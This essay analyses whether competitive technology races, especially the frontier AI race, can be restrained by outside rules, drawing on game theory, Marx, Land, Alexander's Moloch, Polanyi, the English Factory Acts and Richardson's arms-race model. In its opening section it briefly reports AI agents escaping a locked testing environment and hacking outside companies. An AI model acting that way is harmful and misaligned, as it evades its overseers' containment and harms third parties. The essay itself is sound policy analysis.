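# Can competitive technology races be restrained from outside, or only by their own limits?

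## What the question means

A competitive technology race is a contest in which each party's reward depends on being ahead, so an advance by one gives the others a reason to speed up. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier developers, are in such a race. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Because they are so close, a better model from one company threatens the others' customers and funding, and their obvious response is to move faster.

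A process is self-reinforcing when its output increases its rate. Reinvested profit is the simplest example, and Karl Marx and later the philosopher Nick Land built accounts of capitalism around it. A firm that starts with 100 in capital, earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests everything has 110 after one year and 121 after two. Its yearly gain rises from 10 to 11 without any extra work. This growth doesn't require a rival, and competitors can also race without such feedback.

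AI development combines the two, since companies compete for the lead and use AI to build better AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of that feedback are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

Feedback makes growth accelerate only if it is strong enough, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold. Suppose a technology improves by 1 per cent while outside inputs, such as human labour and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs), stay fixed. If the rate of further improvement then rises by more than 1 per cent, growth accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth continues at a steady percentage, as it does with the reinvested capital. If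 it rises by less, growth dies away. By their rough estimate, AI is below the threshold for now. Each one-unit gain on an index of AI capability has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, while self-sustaining acceleration would need 15. They add that the effect has been strengthening.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a race more strictly. It counts an actor as racing only if its decisions about AI come primarily from the aim of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. By that standard, it denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. A definition based on rewards instead of motives also includes companies that would prefer not to hurry, which are the companies that restraint is most likely to help.

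Events in 2026 made the question urgent, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. That same month, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow the whole field. By September Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. There is also strong financial pressure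 against slowing down, as Axios links roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market to expectations about AI.

### Outside of what?

Whether a restraint is internal or external depends on which racer or group of racers one is describing. If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting AI development, each state would face some outside pressure, because the other would watch for violations and could retaliate. For the two states as a group, the treaty would be self-restraint, since nobody else imposed it. Similarly, a US law limiting AI development restrains Anthropic and OpenAI from outside, but in a race between countries it is one racer choosing to slow down. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a treaty and still disagree about whether the race restrained itself.

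An internal limit arises from the race itself, such as rising cost, scarce materials, diminishing returns or the racers' own fear of the outcome. An external restraint is imposed on a racer by anyone else, including another racer. An agreement among racers combines the two, because each party chooses to sign but the others punish cheating. Identifying exactly where a restraint operates is usually more informative than classifying it as internal or external, and there are five places it can operate.

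1. Cost and physics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists four frictions on AI progress: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows mathematically that capability cannot shoot up towards infinity at a finite date unless the time taken to go round the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero.

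2. One racer's choice, or unilateral restraint: one competitor slows while the others remain free to continue. Anthropic did this when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period, Lotz reports, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

3. Agreement among the racers. Fudan University summarises a proposal under which frontier laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, each on condition that the others did too. The proposal depends on verification, the means by which parties to a rule check that the others are keeping it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar demand to Fortune (2026), asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

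4. A state's law. This can set a common rule, one limit that binds every competitor at the same time, at least within the state's borders. Several US states have begun: in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three of these state measures cite AI agents that hacked real companies as a warning. For federal law, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself, alongside testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

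5. Agreement between states. Such an agreement could reach developers in rival countries, but, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) stresses, no global authority exists to enforce it. The parties have to enforce it on each other.

Only cost and physics restrain a race without anyone's consent. Somebody has to decide to apply each of the other four brakes, and the racers have to respond to it. Game theory gives a way to work out how they will respond.

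### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the size of a penalty

Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or to race, without knowing the other's choice. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they end up roughly level and less safe. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 5 and the slower company gets 0.

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival slows, a company scores 5 by racing and 3 by slowing; if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by slowing.

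The outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good, and a game may have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends with different favourite coffee shops who would each rather be together than at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because even the friend who dislikes the coffee there would not leave alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both companies race. An unenforced promise to slow down does not change this, because either company would gain by breaking it.

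The game changes if the reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 2 and everything else stays the same. When its rival slows, a company now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. When its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each company does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria: both slow or both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is also called a trust dilemma.

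In a stag hunt, the obstacle to restraint is doubt about whether the rival will also slow. If the rival slows with probability *q*, slowing is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing is better when *q* is above one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which models competition between states over AI far beyond human ability, sets joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a joint race at 1 and lone restraint at 0. With those payoffs, slowing is better whenever *q* is above one ninth. The paper concludes from this that verification could support a treaty even if it were far from perfect.

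Whether racers have reason to hold back depends largely on how much one gains by getting ahead alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which that prize is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3. They then argue that a lead in AI may not bring the power to dominate everyone else, and cut the prize to 3. Racing then no longer beats restraint when the rival also holds back. Their figures are illustrative, and someone who expects the winner to take everything would keep the prize at 4. The same companies may also face different games over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

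Both games assume that joint restraint beats a joint race, which is not always true. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so judged by these payoffs alone, they would gain nothing by agreeing to restraint. But risk accumulates. Over the whole game, a safe pair expects 59 each, while an unsafe pair expects 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so joint restraint is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. Two developers who disagree about that risk may therefore disagree about whether they are in a dilemma.

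Return to the prisoner's dilemma and put a penalty on racing. The table gives the payoff to one company.

| The company and its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma, penalty 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma, penalty 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Company races, rival slows | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Company slows, rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

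With a penalty of 2.5 for racing, a company does better by slowing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, slowing yields 3 and racing yields 2.5; if the rival races, slowing yields 0 and racing yields −1.5. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, because without a penalty, racing alone yields 2 more than joint restraint. A penalty of 1.5 is too small. Racing against a slow rival still yields 3.5, more than the 3 from slowing, so joint restraint is not an equilibrium. The smaller penalty ends the joint race, but one company then races while the other holds back, which rewards the company that ignores the rule. In the stag hunt, a penalty just above 1 is enough to make slowing better in every case.

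Whether a fine restrains a company depends on the penalty the company expects. A fine of 5 imposed on one violation in three amounts to an expected penalty of about 1.7, which is too low to deter a company that weighs the odds. The cut-off is sharp, since at an expected penalty of 1.9 one company still races while the other holds back, and at 2.1 both slow. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, similarly expect that small changes in incentives or regulation may have large effects on real AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish enforcement, which changes the payoffs, from verification, which only supplies information. Information may be all that is missing in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if a penalty follows.

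### Three different doubts about outside pressure

People who doubt that anyone can restrain a race from outside may mean that outside pressure never works, that it works only by changing what the racers want, or that it works but comes late. People often make these claims together, but the claims have very different consequences.

The best support for the claim that outside pressure never works comes from results like the one in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, the only equilibrium of the AI race is for everyone to accelerate, even though everyone would be better off if all held back. But that equilibrium depends on the payoffs, and a penalty changes the payoffs. The result therefore implies that nothing outside can stop the race only if nobody can impose a large enough penalty. The paper gives reasons to think nobody can, including that training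 runs can be hidden and models are easy to copy. These are obstacles to enforcement, and they matter more between states than within one, where courts and police already exist.

Outside pressure mostly works by changing what the racers want, but this doesn't mean that only the racers can restrain themselves. The company facing a penalty of 2.5 slows because the penalty makes slowing in its interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise describes regulation as shaping market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, and takes this as a reason to think that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. A government can also remove the option of racing without changing the wish to race, by seizing chips or cutting power to a data centre.

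A more serious worry is that laws may come too late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that legislation takes time in a democracy, and should, if the public is to deliberate. If some measure of capability doubled every six months, a law that took two years to pass would apply to systems sixteen times as capable as those its drafters had in mind. But someone who raises this objection still accepts that the law would bind once it came into force. Unlike someone convinced that outside pressure never works, they have a reason to start early, or to give a regulator powers in advance that it can use quickly.

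## Whether anything outside a self-reinforcing process can restrain it

Karl Marx gave one of the first full accounts of an economy that speeds itself up and pushes past the limits it meets. Later writers, above all Nick Land, concluded from it that governments cannot steer such a process. If they are right, there is little point in arguing over which AI law or treaty to adopt. Marx did not draw that conclusion, and the long chapter on the English factory laws in *Capital* contains some of the best evidence against it.

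### Marx on why firms keep growing

The argument starts from what people want money for. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread exchanges a commodity for money and the money for another commodity. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, in *Reviews of Capital*, writes this as C—M—C and contrasts it with M—C—M, in which a merchant spends money on goods to sell them for money. The weaver's need for bread can be met, but the merchant's circuit makes sense only if it ends with more money than it began with, say 110 instead of 100, and 110 is no more natural a stopping point than 100 was.

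A merchant might still choose to stop and live on the 10, but competition makes that choice dangerous. Suppose every mill makes a bolt of cloth for 10 shillings and sells it for 12. One mill buys a machine that cuts its cost to 8, and drops its price to 11. It now earns 3 shillings a bolt, while rivals who match the price earn 1. They have to buy the machine too, and once they all have it, the first mill loses its advantage and the mills start looking for the next machine. Schauerte, in *Reading Capital as Crisis Theory*, identifies this temporary extra profit as the motive for constantly raising productivity. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx writes that firms have to improve and expand "under penalty of ruin".

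Expansion soon meets limits such as demand, since people eat only so much grain. In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from the late 1850s, Marx describes owners responding by opening new markets, spreading existing wants to more people, and creating products that nobody needed before. He generalises that for capital "Every limit appears as a barrier to be overcome." He adds a little later that treating a limit as passable does not mean having really passed it, so the line does not prove that nothing can hold capitalism back.

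Marx thought some barriers would always come back because they arise from producing for profit. Each owner wants to pay low wages but also wants customers with money to spend, and most customers live on wages. So factories can stand idle while people go without the goods those factories could make. This is what Marx means in *Capital Vol. III Part III* when he writes that the "real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself". He expected this conflict to cause crises, which ruin some firms, lower the price of their equipment and let the survivors start again.

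### The falling rate of profit

Marx also offered a way to measure the barrier. An owner spends *c* on machinery and materials and *v* on wages. The workers add more value than they receive in wages, and the difference, *s*, is the owner's profit. The rate of profit is

*s* / (*c* + *v*).

In Marx's theory only labour adds new value, so as firms spend more on machines for each worker, the profit on each pound invested tends to fall. In his example in *Capital Vol. III*, wages and surplus value stay at 100 each. If the value of machinery and materials rises from 100 to 300, the rate of profit falls from 100/200, or 50 per cent, to 100/400, or 25 per cent.

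A falling rate of profit does not have to slow investment at first. In another of Marx's examples, total investment triples from 6 million to 18 million and the rate halves from 33⅓ to 16⅔ per cent, yet total profit rises from 2 million to 3 million. The fall can even speed investment up. Schauerte describes a firm that makes 400 on an investment of 1,000. If the rate drops from 40 to 20 per cent, the firm has to invest 2,000 to make the same 400. Large firms can find the extra money, and smaller ones turn to speculation.

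The main objection to the claim that the rate of profit falls is that better machinery also makes goods cheaper, including workers' food and the machines themselves. The first two rows below use Marx's figures. The last two extend them, keeping the value workers add (*v* + *s*) at 200.

| Situation | *c* | *v* | *s* | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little machinery | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
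| More machinery | 300 | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| More machinery, and workers' goods cost half as much | 300 | 50 | 150 | 43% |
| More machinery, and it also costs half as much | 150 | 50 | 150 | 75% |

The same advance can halve the rate of profit or raise it by half, depending on how much cheaper things become. Marx knew about these effects and called the law a tendency because of them. He replied that the surplus has a limit. In the table it can never exceed 200, even if the workers are paid nothing, so once *c* passes 800 the rate must be below 25 per cent. But this argument works only if *c* keeps growing in value, and cheaper machinery holds *c* down.

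Reading Capital's *The Law Itself* notes that the law remains controversial and names Michael Heinrich among those who reject it. Heinrich objects that Marx never showed which of the two effects must outweigh the other. The economist Nobuo Okishio made a sharper version of this objection in 1961. Firms adopt a new technique only if it cuts their costs, and Okishio proved that such techniques cannot lower the general rate of profit if real wages stay the same.

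Mattick (1969) defends Marx in *The Limits of the Mixed Economy* but concedes that nobody can determine when the critical point will arrive, so anyone hoping that a race will exhaust itself in this way could wait indefinitely. He also observes that wars, unprofitable spending and political intervention constantly slow accumulation, so the theory does not imply that politics is futile. Marx himself expected compulsion to have some effect, since he writes in *Capital Volume One* that capital disregards the worker's health "unless under compulsion from society".

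### Land and effective accelerationism

Land kept Marx's feedback loop but dropped the expectation that workers would end it. His essay *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014) uses "acceleration" to mean the way capital accumulates over time. People divert resources from immediate consumption into better tools, and the tools yield more resources to divert. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* contrasts this with a thermostat or a steam engine's governor, which holds a system steady by correcting any drift. He argues that commerce and industry form the opposite kind of circuit because each stimulates the other. In his view, humanity is the circuit's "temporary host, not its master".

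Much of Land's case against restraint is that outside pressure comes late. Thinking, consulting and legislating are slow, and the faster events move, the less time people have for them. Land suspects that if the public is only now beginning to discuss acceleration, it is "just in time to be too late".

Land is less sure than some of his admirers that outside restraints must fail. *Teleoplexy* predicts that modern civilisation's typical practical task will be to control the explosion through governance and regulation. It allows that a state or another large institution might stop the process altogether. In the blog post *Re-accelerationism*, Land treats institutions as actually slowing capitalism.

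Land comes closest to ruling out restraint through his definition of capital. He counts anything that consistently feeds acceleration as capital, and treats every other feature of capitalism as an accident that will drop away. Because this definition excludes whatever has been restrained, no factory law or treaty could count as evidence for or against the claim that capital can't be restrained.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement of technologists that took up this picture in 2022 and made it optimistic. Land did not promise that the process would be good for people, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine", presents it as the source of material abundance, and argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

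Whether slowing AI would lead to more deaths depends on what AI would cure and what it would endanger, and the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show either. Andreessen's warning against slowing AI is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop the machine, because it assumes that somebody could slow AI. His firm's fight against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, is weaker evidence of that assumption, since a law could do harm without slowing anything.

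### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees with much of Land's diagnosis but rejects his conclusion. Moloch is the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for competition in which everyone gives up something they value and nobody ends up ahead.

In one of the essay's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their own profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699.

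This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. A farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, no matter how many others have already done so. Farmers who care only about profit therefore all switch off their filters and end up with nothing. A reliable fine of more than $299 a month would keep every filter running.

Alexander lists four things that have so far kept such competition from consuming everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, firms' need to please customers and workers, and coordination, which includes government. He worries that technology will wear most of them away. Alexander reads Land as advising humans to comply with forces they cannot beat. He refuses, because he thinks humans owe no obedience to a process that operates without regard to their values. His remedy is "a Gardener over the entire universe", in practice a superintelligent AI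 that shares human values and that no competitor can escape.

The fish farmers need only somebody with the power to fine them on their one lake. The case for a universal authority depends on a further worry, that a lake with rules will lose out to a lake without them. That worry is serious between rival states but much weaker within a single state.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* holds that the argument it criticizes seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. On this lake, that might not be enough. Suppose being 95 per cent selfish means that a farmer counts a dollar lost by somebody else as five cents. Switching off one filter gains the farmer $299 and costs the other farms $999 between them, which the farmer would count as about $50. The farmer would have to count other people's dollars at about 30 cents for goodwill to keep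 the filter on.

### Polanyi's counter-movement

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought that unlimited markets provoke their own restraint. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that a full market economy has to treat labour, land and money as if people had produced them for sale. But labour is human activity and land is nature, and a market with complete control over them would destroy both. People therefore protect themselves with factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and central banks. Polanyi called this pattern a double movement, in which markets expand and a counter-movement checks them.

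Polanyi's evidence was that governments with very different politics passed similar laws. Victorian Britain, Bismarck's Germany and republican France all went through a period of freer markets and then passed laws on factory conditions, public health and social insurance. The supporters of these laws shared no doctrine, so he inferred that they were responding to the same damage.

None of this guarantees a prompt or wise response. Polanyi thought that protective measures also disrupted the market economy, and that the resulting strain helped bring fascism to power. Society's protection of itself also depended on particular people to write the bills, vote for them and inspect the mills, and in England they nearly failed.

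### What the factory laws limited

Marx's history of the English labour laws is openly partisan, but he took much of it from the reports of government factory inspectors. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and children went on working through the night. The Act of 1833, which covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, was the first with paid inspectors to enforce it, and later Acts tightened it.

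| Act | Whom it covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | Children from 9 to 13 | 8 hours a day, in full force from 1836 |
| 1833 | Young people from 13 to 18 | 12 hours a day |
| 1844 | Children under 13 | 6½ hours a day, in some cases 7 |
| 1844 | Women, on the same terms as young people | 12 hours a day |
| 1847 | Women and young people | 11 hours a day, then 10 from May 1848 |
| 1850 | Women and young people | 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturdays |

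The first mill inspectors could hardly enforce the limits on children's working hours. A mill could lawfully run for 15 hours, from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night, and the owner could start, stop and restart each child's work at any time in between. To prove a violation, an inspector would have had to follow a child around all day. In 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary that they could not control this system of relays.

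The Act of 1844 made cheating easier to detect. The working day of every child and young person now counted from when the first of them started in the morning. Owners had to set the factory clock by a public one, such as the railway's, post a notice of the hours, and give everyone their meals at the same time. An inspector could then tell from the clock and the notice whether the people at the machines should be there. Parliament also lowered the minimum working age from 9 to 8 as a concession to the mill owners.

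Mill owners fought the ten-hour limit much harder. Many brought the relays back, moving young workers from room to room and sometimes from one factory to another. In August 1848 the Home Secretary advised inspectors not to prosecute owners for relays alone, unless they had reason to believe that somebody had worked too long. Inspectors in England prosecuted anyway, but some of the magistrates who heard the cases owned mills themselves. In Stockport, the inspector had refused a relay scheme proposed by a cotton spinner called Eskrigge. Eskrigge later tried another spinner accused of running the same scheme, acquitted him, and then introduced it in his own factory.

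Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions, and the magistrates supported him in only one. He stopped prosecuting relay cases and counted 114 mills working by shifts, a number that was rising fast. Even when owners were convicted, the fine could be small. In 1836 mill owners near Batley in Yorkshire were fined £20 for keeping five boys at work from Friday morning to Saturday afternoon, with an hour's sleep at midnight. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer held that the wording of the 1844 Act did not effectively prohibit relays, and owners who had been too nervous to use them began to do so.

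Public anger and the mill owners' complaints about the confusion led to a compromise later that year. Owners gained half an hour on weekdays. In exchange, all work by women and young people had to fall between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. That left exactly ten and a half hours for work, so there was no spare time in which to hide more. An Act of 1853 closed a remaining gap for children. No Act limited the hours of adult men, but most got the shorter day too, because the mills could not run without the women and children.

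Working hours fell and stayed down in industries whose owners had resisted for decades, which shows that outside pressure can work. This history also supports the claim that such pressure comes late. Half a century passed between the first Act and the settlement of 1853, which came too late to help a child who worked nights in 1820. The law did not cover bleaching and dyeing until 1860 or lace until 1861, and two Acts of 1867 extended it to most of the remaining factories and many small workshops.

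The politics fit Polanyi's account only in part. As he would expect, the reformers were a mixed alliance. Factory workers campaigned for a ten-hour working day, and Tory landowners joined them because they were angry at manufacturers for fighting to repeal the Corn Laws, the duties that kept grain prices high. But the alliance could break, and the counter-movement depended too heavily on who needed whose support to be automatic. When the Chartist movement for workers' political rights collapsed in 1848, Marx reports, the mill owners no longer saw a need for restraint and turned against all the factory legislation since 1833.

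### The potteries that asked for a law

Some mill owners had obeyed the Act of 1833 and complained to Parliament about competitors who broke it. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, went further and asked for legislation to cover their own trade. They deplored the conditions in which children worked, but wrote in their memorial that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could end those conditions. According to Marx, competition did not allow any one firm to shorten hours voluntarily.

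The players themselves were describing a prisoner's dilemma. They may also have had other motives. A large firm could probably bear the cost of shorter hours more easily than a small rival, and with a government commission already investigating child labour, a law may have looked likely anyway. Even so, they would rather be bound by a rule along with their competitors than keep the freedom they had, and they did not trust themselves to establish such a rule by agreement.

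Events in Blackburn eight years later suggest that they were right. When the price of cotton rose in 1871, the town's manufacturers agreed to work shorter hours for a fixed period. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

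Both cases support the claim that outside pressure works by changing what the racers want. The law had to make short hours affordable for owners, by ensuring that competitors kept them too, and long hours expensive. It did not have to make owners care more about children. Where magistrates would not convict, as in Lancashire in 1849, long hours stayed cheap and many owners chose them.

### Where the investment went

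None of this stopped industry from growing. In 1844, while Parliament was debating working hours, the manufacturer Robert Gardner cut the day at two mills in Preston from twelve hours to eleven. After about a year, the mills were producing the same amount at the same cost. In the weaving department, where the work and conditions had not changed, average weekly earnings rose slightly, from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d., because people worked more steadily. Horner had reasoned that eleven hours could never produce as much as twelve because owners already ran their machines at the highest safe speed. Ten years later, he cited this prediction as an example of how badly he had underestimated the machines and the workers.

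After the Ten Hours Act, owners bought more machinery and ran it faster. The spindles on spinning mules turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 in 1862. Between 1850 and 1856, the number of spindles in British factories rose by 31 per cent, from 25.6 million to 33.5 million, and the number of looms by 22 per cent. Between 1856 and 1862, silk spindles increased by 27 per cent while the silk workforce shrank by 7 per cent. Marx puts the growth of English cotton and other factories at 32 per cent in the twelve years to 1850 and 86 per cent in the next six.

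According to the factory reports, shorter hours prompted these improvements. It is hard to say how much of the growth they explain, since trade was also recovering from the slump of 1846–47 and free trade had opened new markets. But the figures show that limiting hours did not stop investment. Owners who could no longer lengthen the working day invested in getting more out of each hour. This was an early case of displacement, in which competitive effort moves from what a rule limits to what it leaves unrestricted.

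On this point, the history of the Factory Acts supports Marx and Land more than a simple story of successful regulation would suggest. The Acts got children out of the mills at night, as reformers wanted, but they did not slow the accumulation of capital and may have helped to speed it up. Mill work also became more demanding. In 1863 William Ferrand told the House of Commons that weavers who used to mind two looms with two helpers now minded three with none, and even the inspectors, who praised the Acts, admitted that the faster work was damaging people's health.

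## Identifying the kind of race

A restraint that suits one race can be useless in another, and in some models it does harm, so anyone designing one first has to work out why the competitors keep racing. The Staffordshire potters asked for a law because any firm that shortened its hours alone would have lost business. Two companies in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down if the other does, might need only proof that the other had slowed down.

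The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt treat racing as a single choice between two options, but real competitors keep adjusting to each other. For example, a government raises its military budget after seeing its neighbour's, and the neighbour responds the following year. The best-known mathematical model of an arms race describes this back-and-forth.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and tried, while there, to write down the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out for two countries with arms *x* and *y*:

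*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to the rival's arms. The term −*ax* is what Richardson called fatigue, because a country's own spending slows further spending. The constant *g* stands for grievances, which would lead the country to arm even if the rival had no weapons.

Suppose two identical countries each have a grievance of 10, a reaction of 0.5 and a fatigue of 1. When each has 20 units of arms, reaction adds 10, grievance adds 10 and fatigue subtracts 20, so neither side changes. If both start higher, fatigue subtracts more than reaction and grievance add, and they fall back to 20. If the reaction is 1.2 instead, arms grow by 36 − 30 + 10, or 16 units a year, when each side has 30, and by 22 a year when each has 60, so the race keeps accelerating. A race settles only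 if fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning that the product of the two countries' fatigue values, *ab*, is greater than the product of their reaction values, *kl*.

| Case (*g* = *h* = 10) | Reaction (*k* and *l*) | Fatigue (*a* and *b*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reaction | 0.5 | 1 | Settles at 20 each |
| Strong reaction | 1.2 | 1 | Runs away |
| Strong reaction, higher costs | 1.2 | 1.5 | Settles at 33.3 each |
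| Treaty halves the reaction | 0.6 | 1 | Settles at 25 each |

Either higher costs or a treaty can stop the runaway race, though with these numbers the treaty leaves both countries with fewer arms. Settling grievances is less effective. With *g* at zero and everything else as in the runaway case, two countries with 30 units each still add 6 a year, because each is arming only in response to the other.

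The race is stable when the product of the two countries' reactions is below 1, so one country can sometimes stabilise it alone. If it cuts its own reaction to 0.6 while its rival's stays at 1.2, the product is 0.72 and the race settles. But it settles at 57 units for the restrained country and 79 for its rival, so the restrained country's government would have to accept being permanently behind.

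Smith notes that three countries may race without limit even if any two of them alone would reach a stable level. Suppose each country reacts at 0.6 to each of the others. Two countries would settle at 25, but adding a third doubles each country's total reaction to 1.2, and all three escalate without limit. A treaty between the two largest competitors may therefore fail if a third has not signed it.

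### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances had the same reaction strength, *k*, and the same fatigue rate, *a*. Adding their two equations then gives the yearly growth of combined spending as (*k* − *a*) times combined spending, plus a constant. A graph of growth against combined spending should therefore be a straight line with slope *k* − *a*. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.73.

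| Period | Average combined spending (£ million) | Actual growth (£ million) | Growth on the fitted line (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson as being "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". The fitted line reaches zero growth at about £195 million, and below that figure spending would shrink. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909. If the line is taken literally, a joint cut of little more than 2 per cent that year would have made spending start to fall.

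A race can shrink in this model because *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson's letter to *Nature*, redefined *x* as threats minus co-operation, so that friendly contact such as trade and travel counts as negative arms. With enough co-operation, the constant term becomes negative, and a race with strong reactions then has a tipping point, above which it explodes and below which it fades away.

Four points are not much evidence for any of this. The slope also gives only the difference between *k* and *a*. It would be 0.73 if each alliance reacted strongly to the other, with *k* at 1.73 and *a* at 1, but also if neither reacted and each had an arms industry that lobbied for ever larger budgets, with *k* at zero and *a* at −0.73. Smith notes more generally that internal growth, or a shared response to a third country, can produce the same figures as a race. The difference matters a great deal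 for policy, because a treaty that works by reducing reactions has no effect if neither side is reacting to the other.

Later tests have mostly found little support for Richardson's model. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing and found that in most pairs, each side's spending was independent of the other's. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type is limited. India and Pakistan are a partial exception. Their military spending fitted the pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

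Failed tests don't quite refute the model either, because it is so loosely specified. Researchers can measure arms by budgets, warheads or share of national income, and can interpret *a* as exhaustion or bureaucratic inertia. Someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that fits the data. Richardson thought the equations described only "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

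The model is more useful for working out what a restraint would have to change than for forecasting. It also suggests what evidence to look for. If two AI companies' spending on compute rises together, both may be responding to better chips or eager investors. There is much better evidence of a reaction when a company brings forward a release or raises its budget after a rival unexpectedly moves ahead.

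### Jervis and the fear of attack

Richardson's equations do not explain why one country reacts strongly to its neighbour's weapons and another hardly at all. The political scientist Robert Jervis offered an answer in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it does not want to attack them. Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence, and on whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

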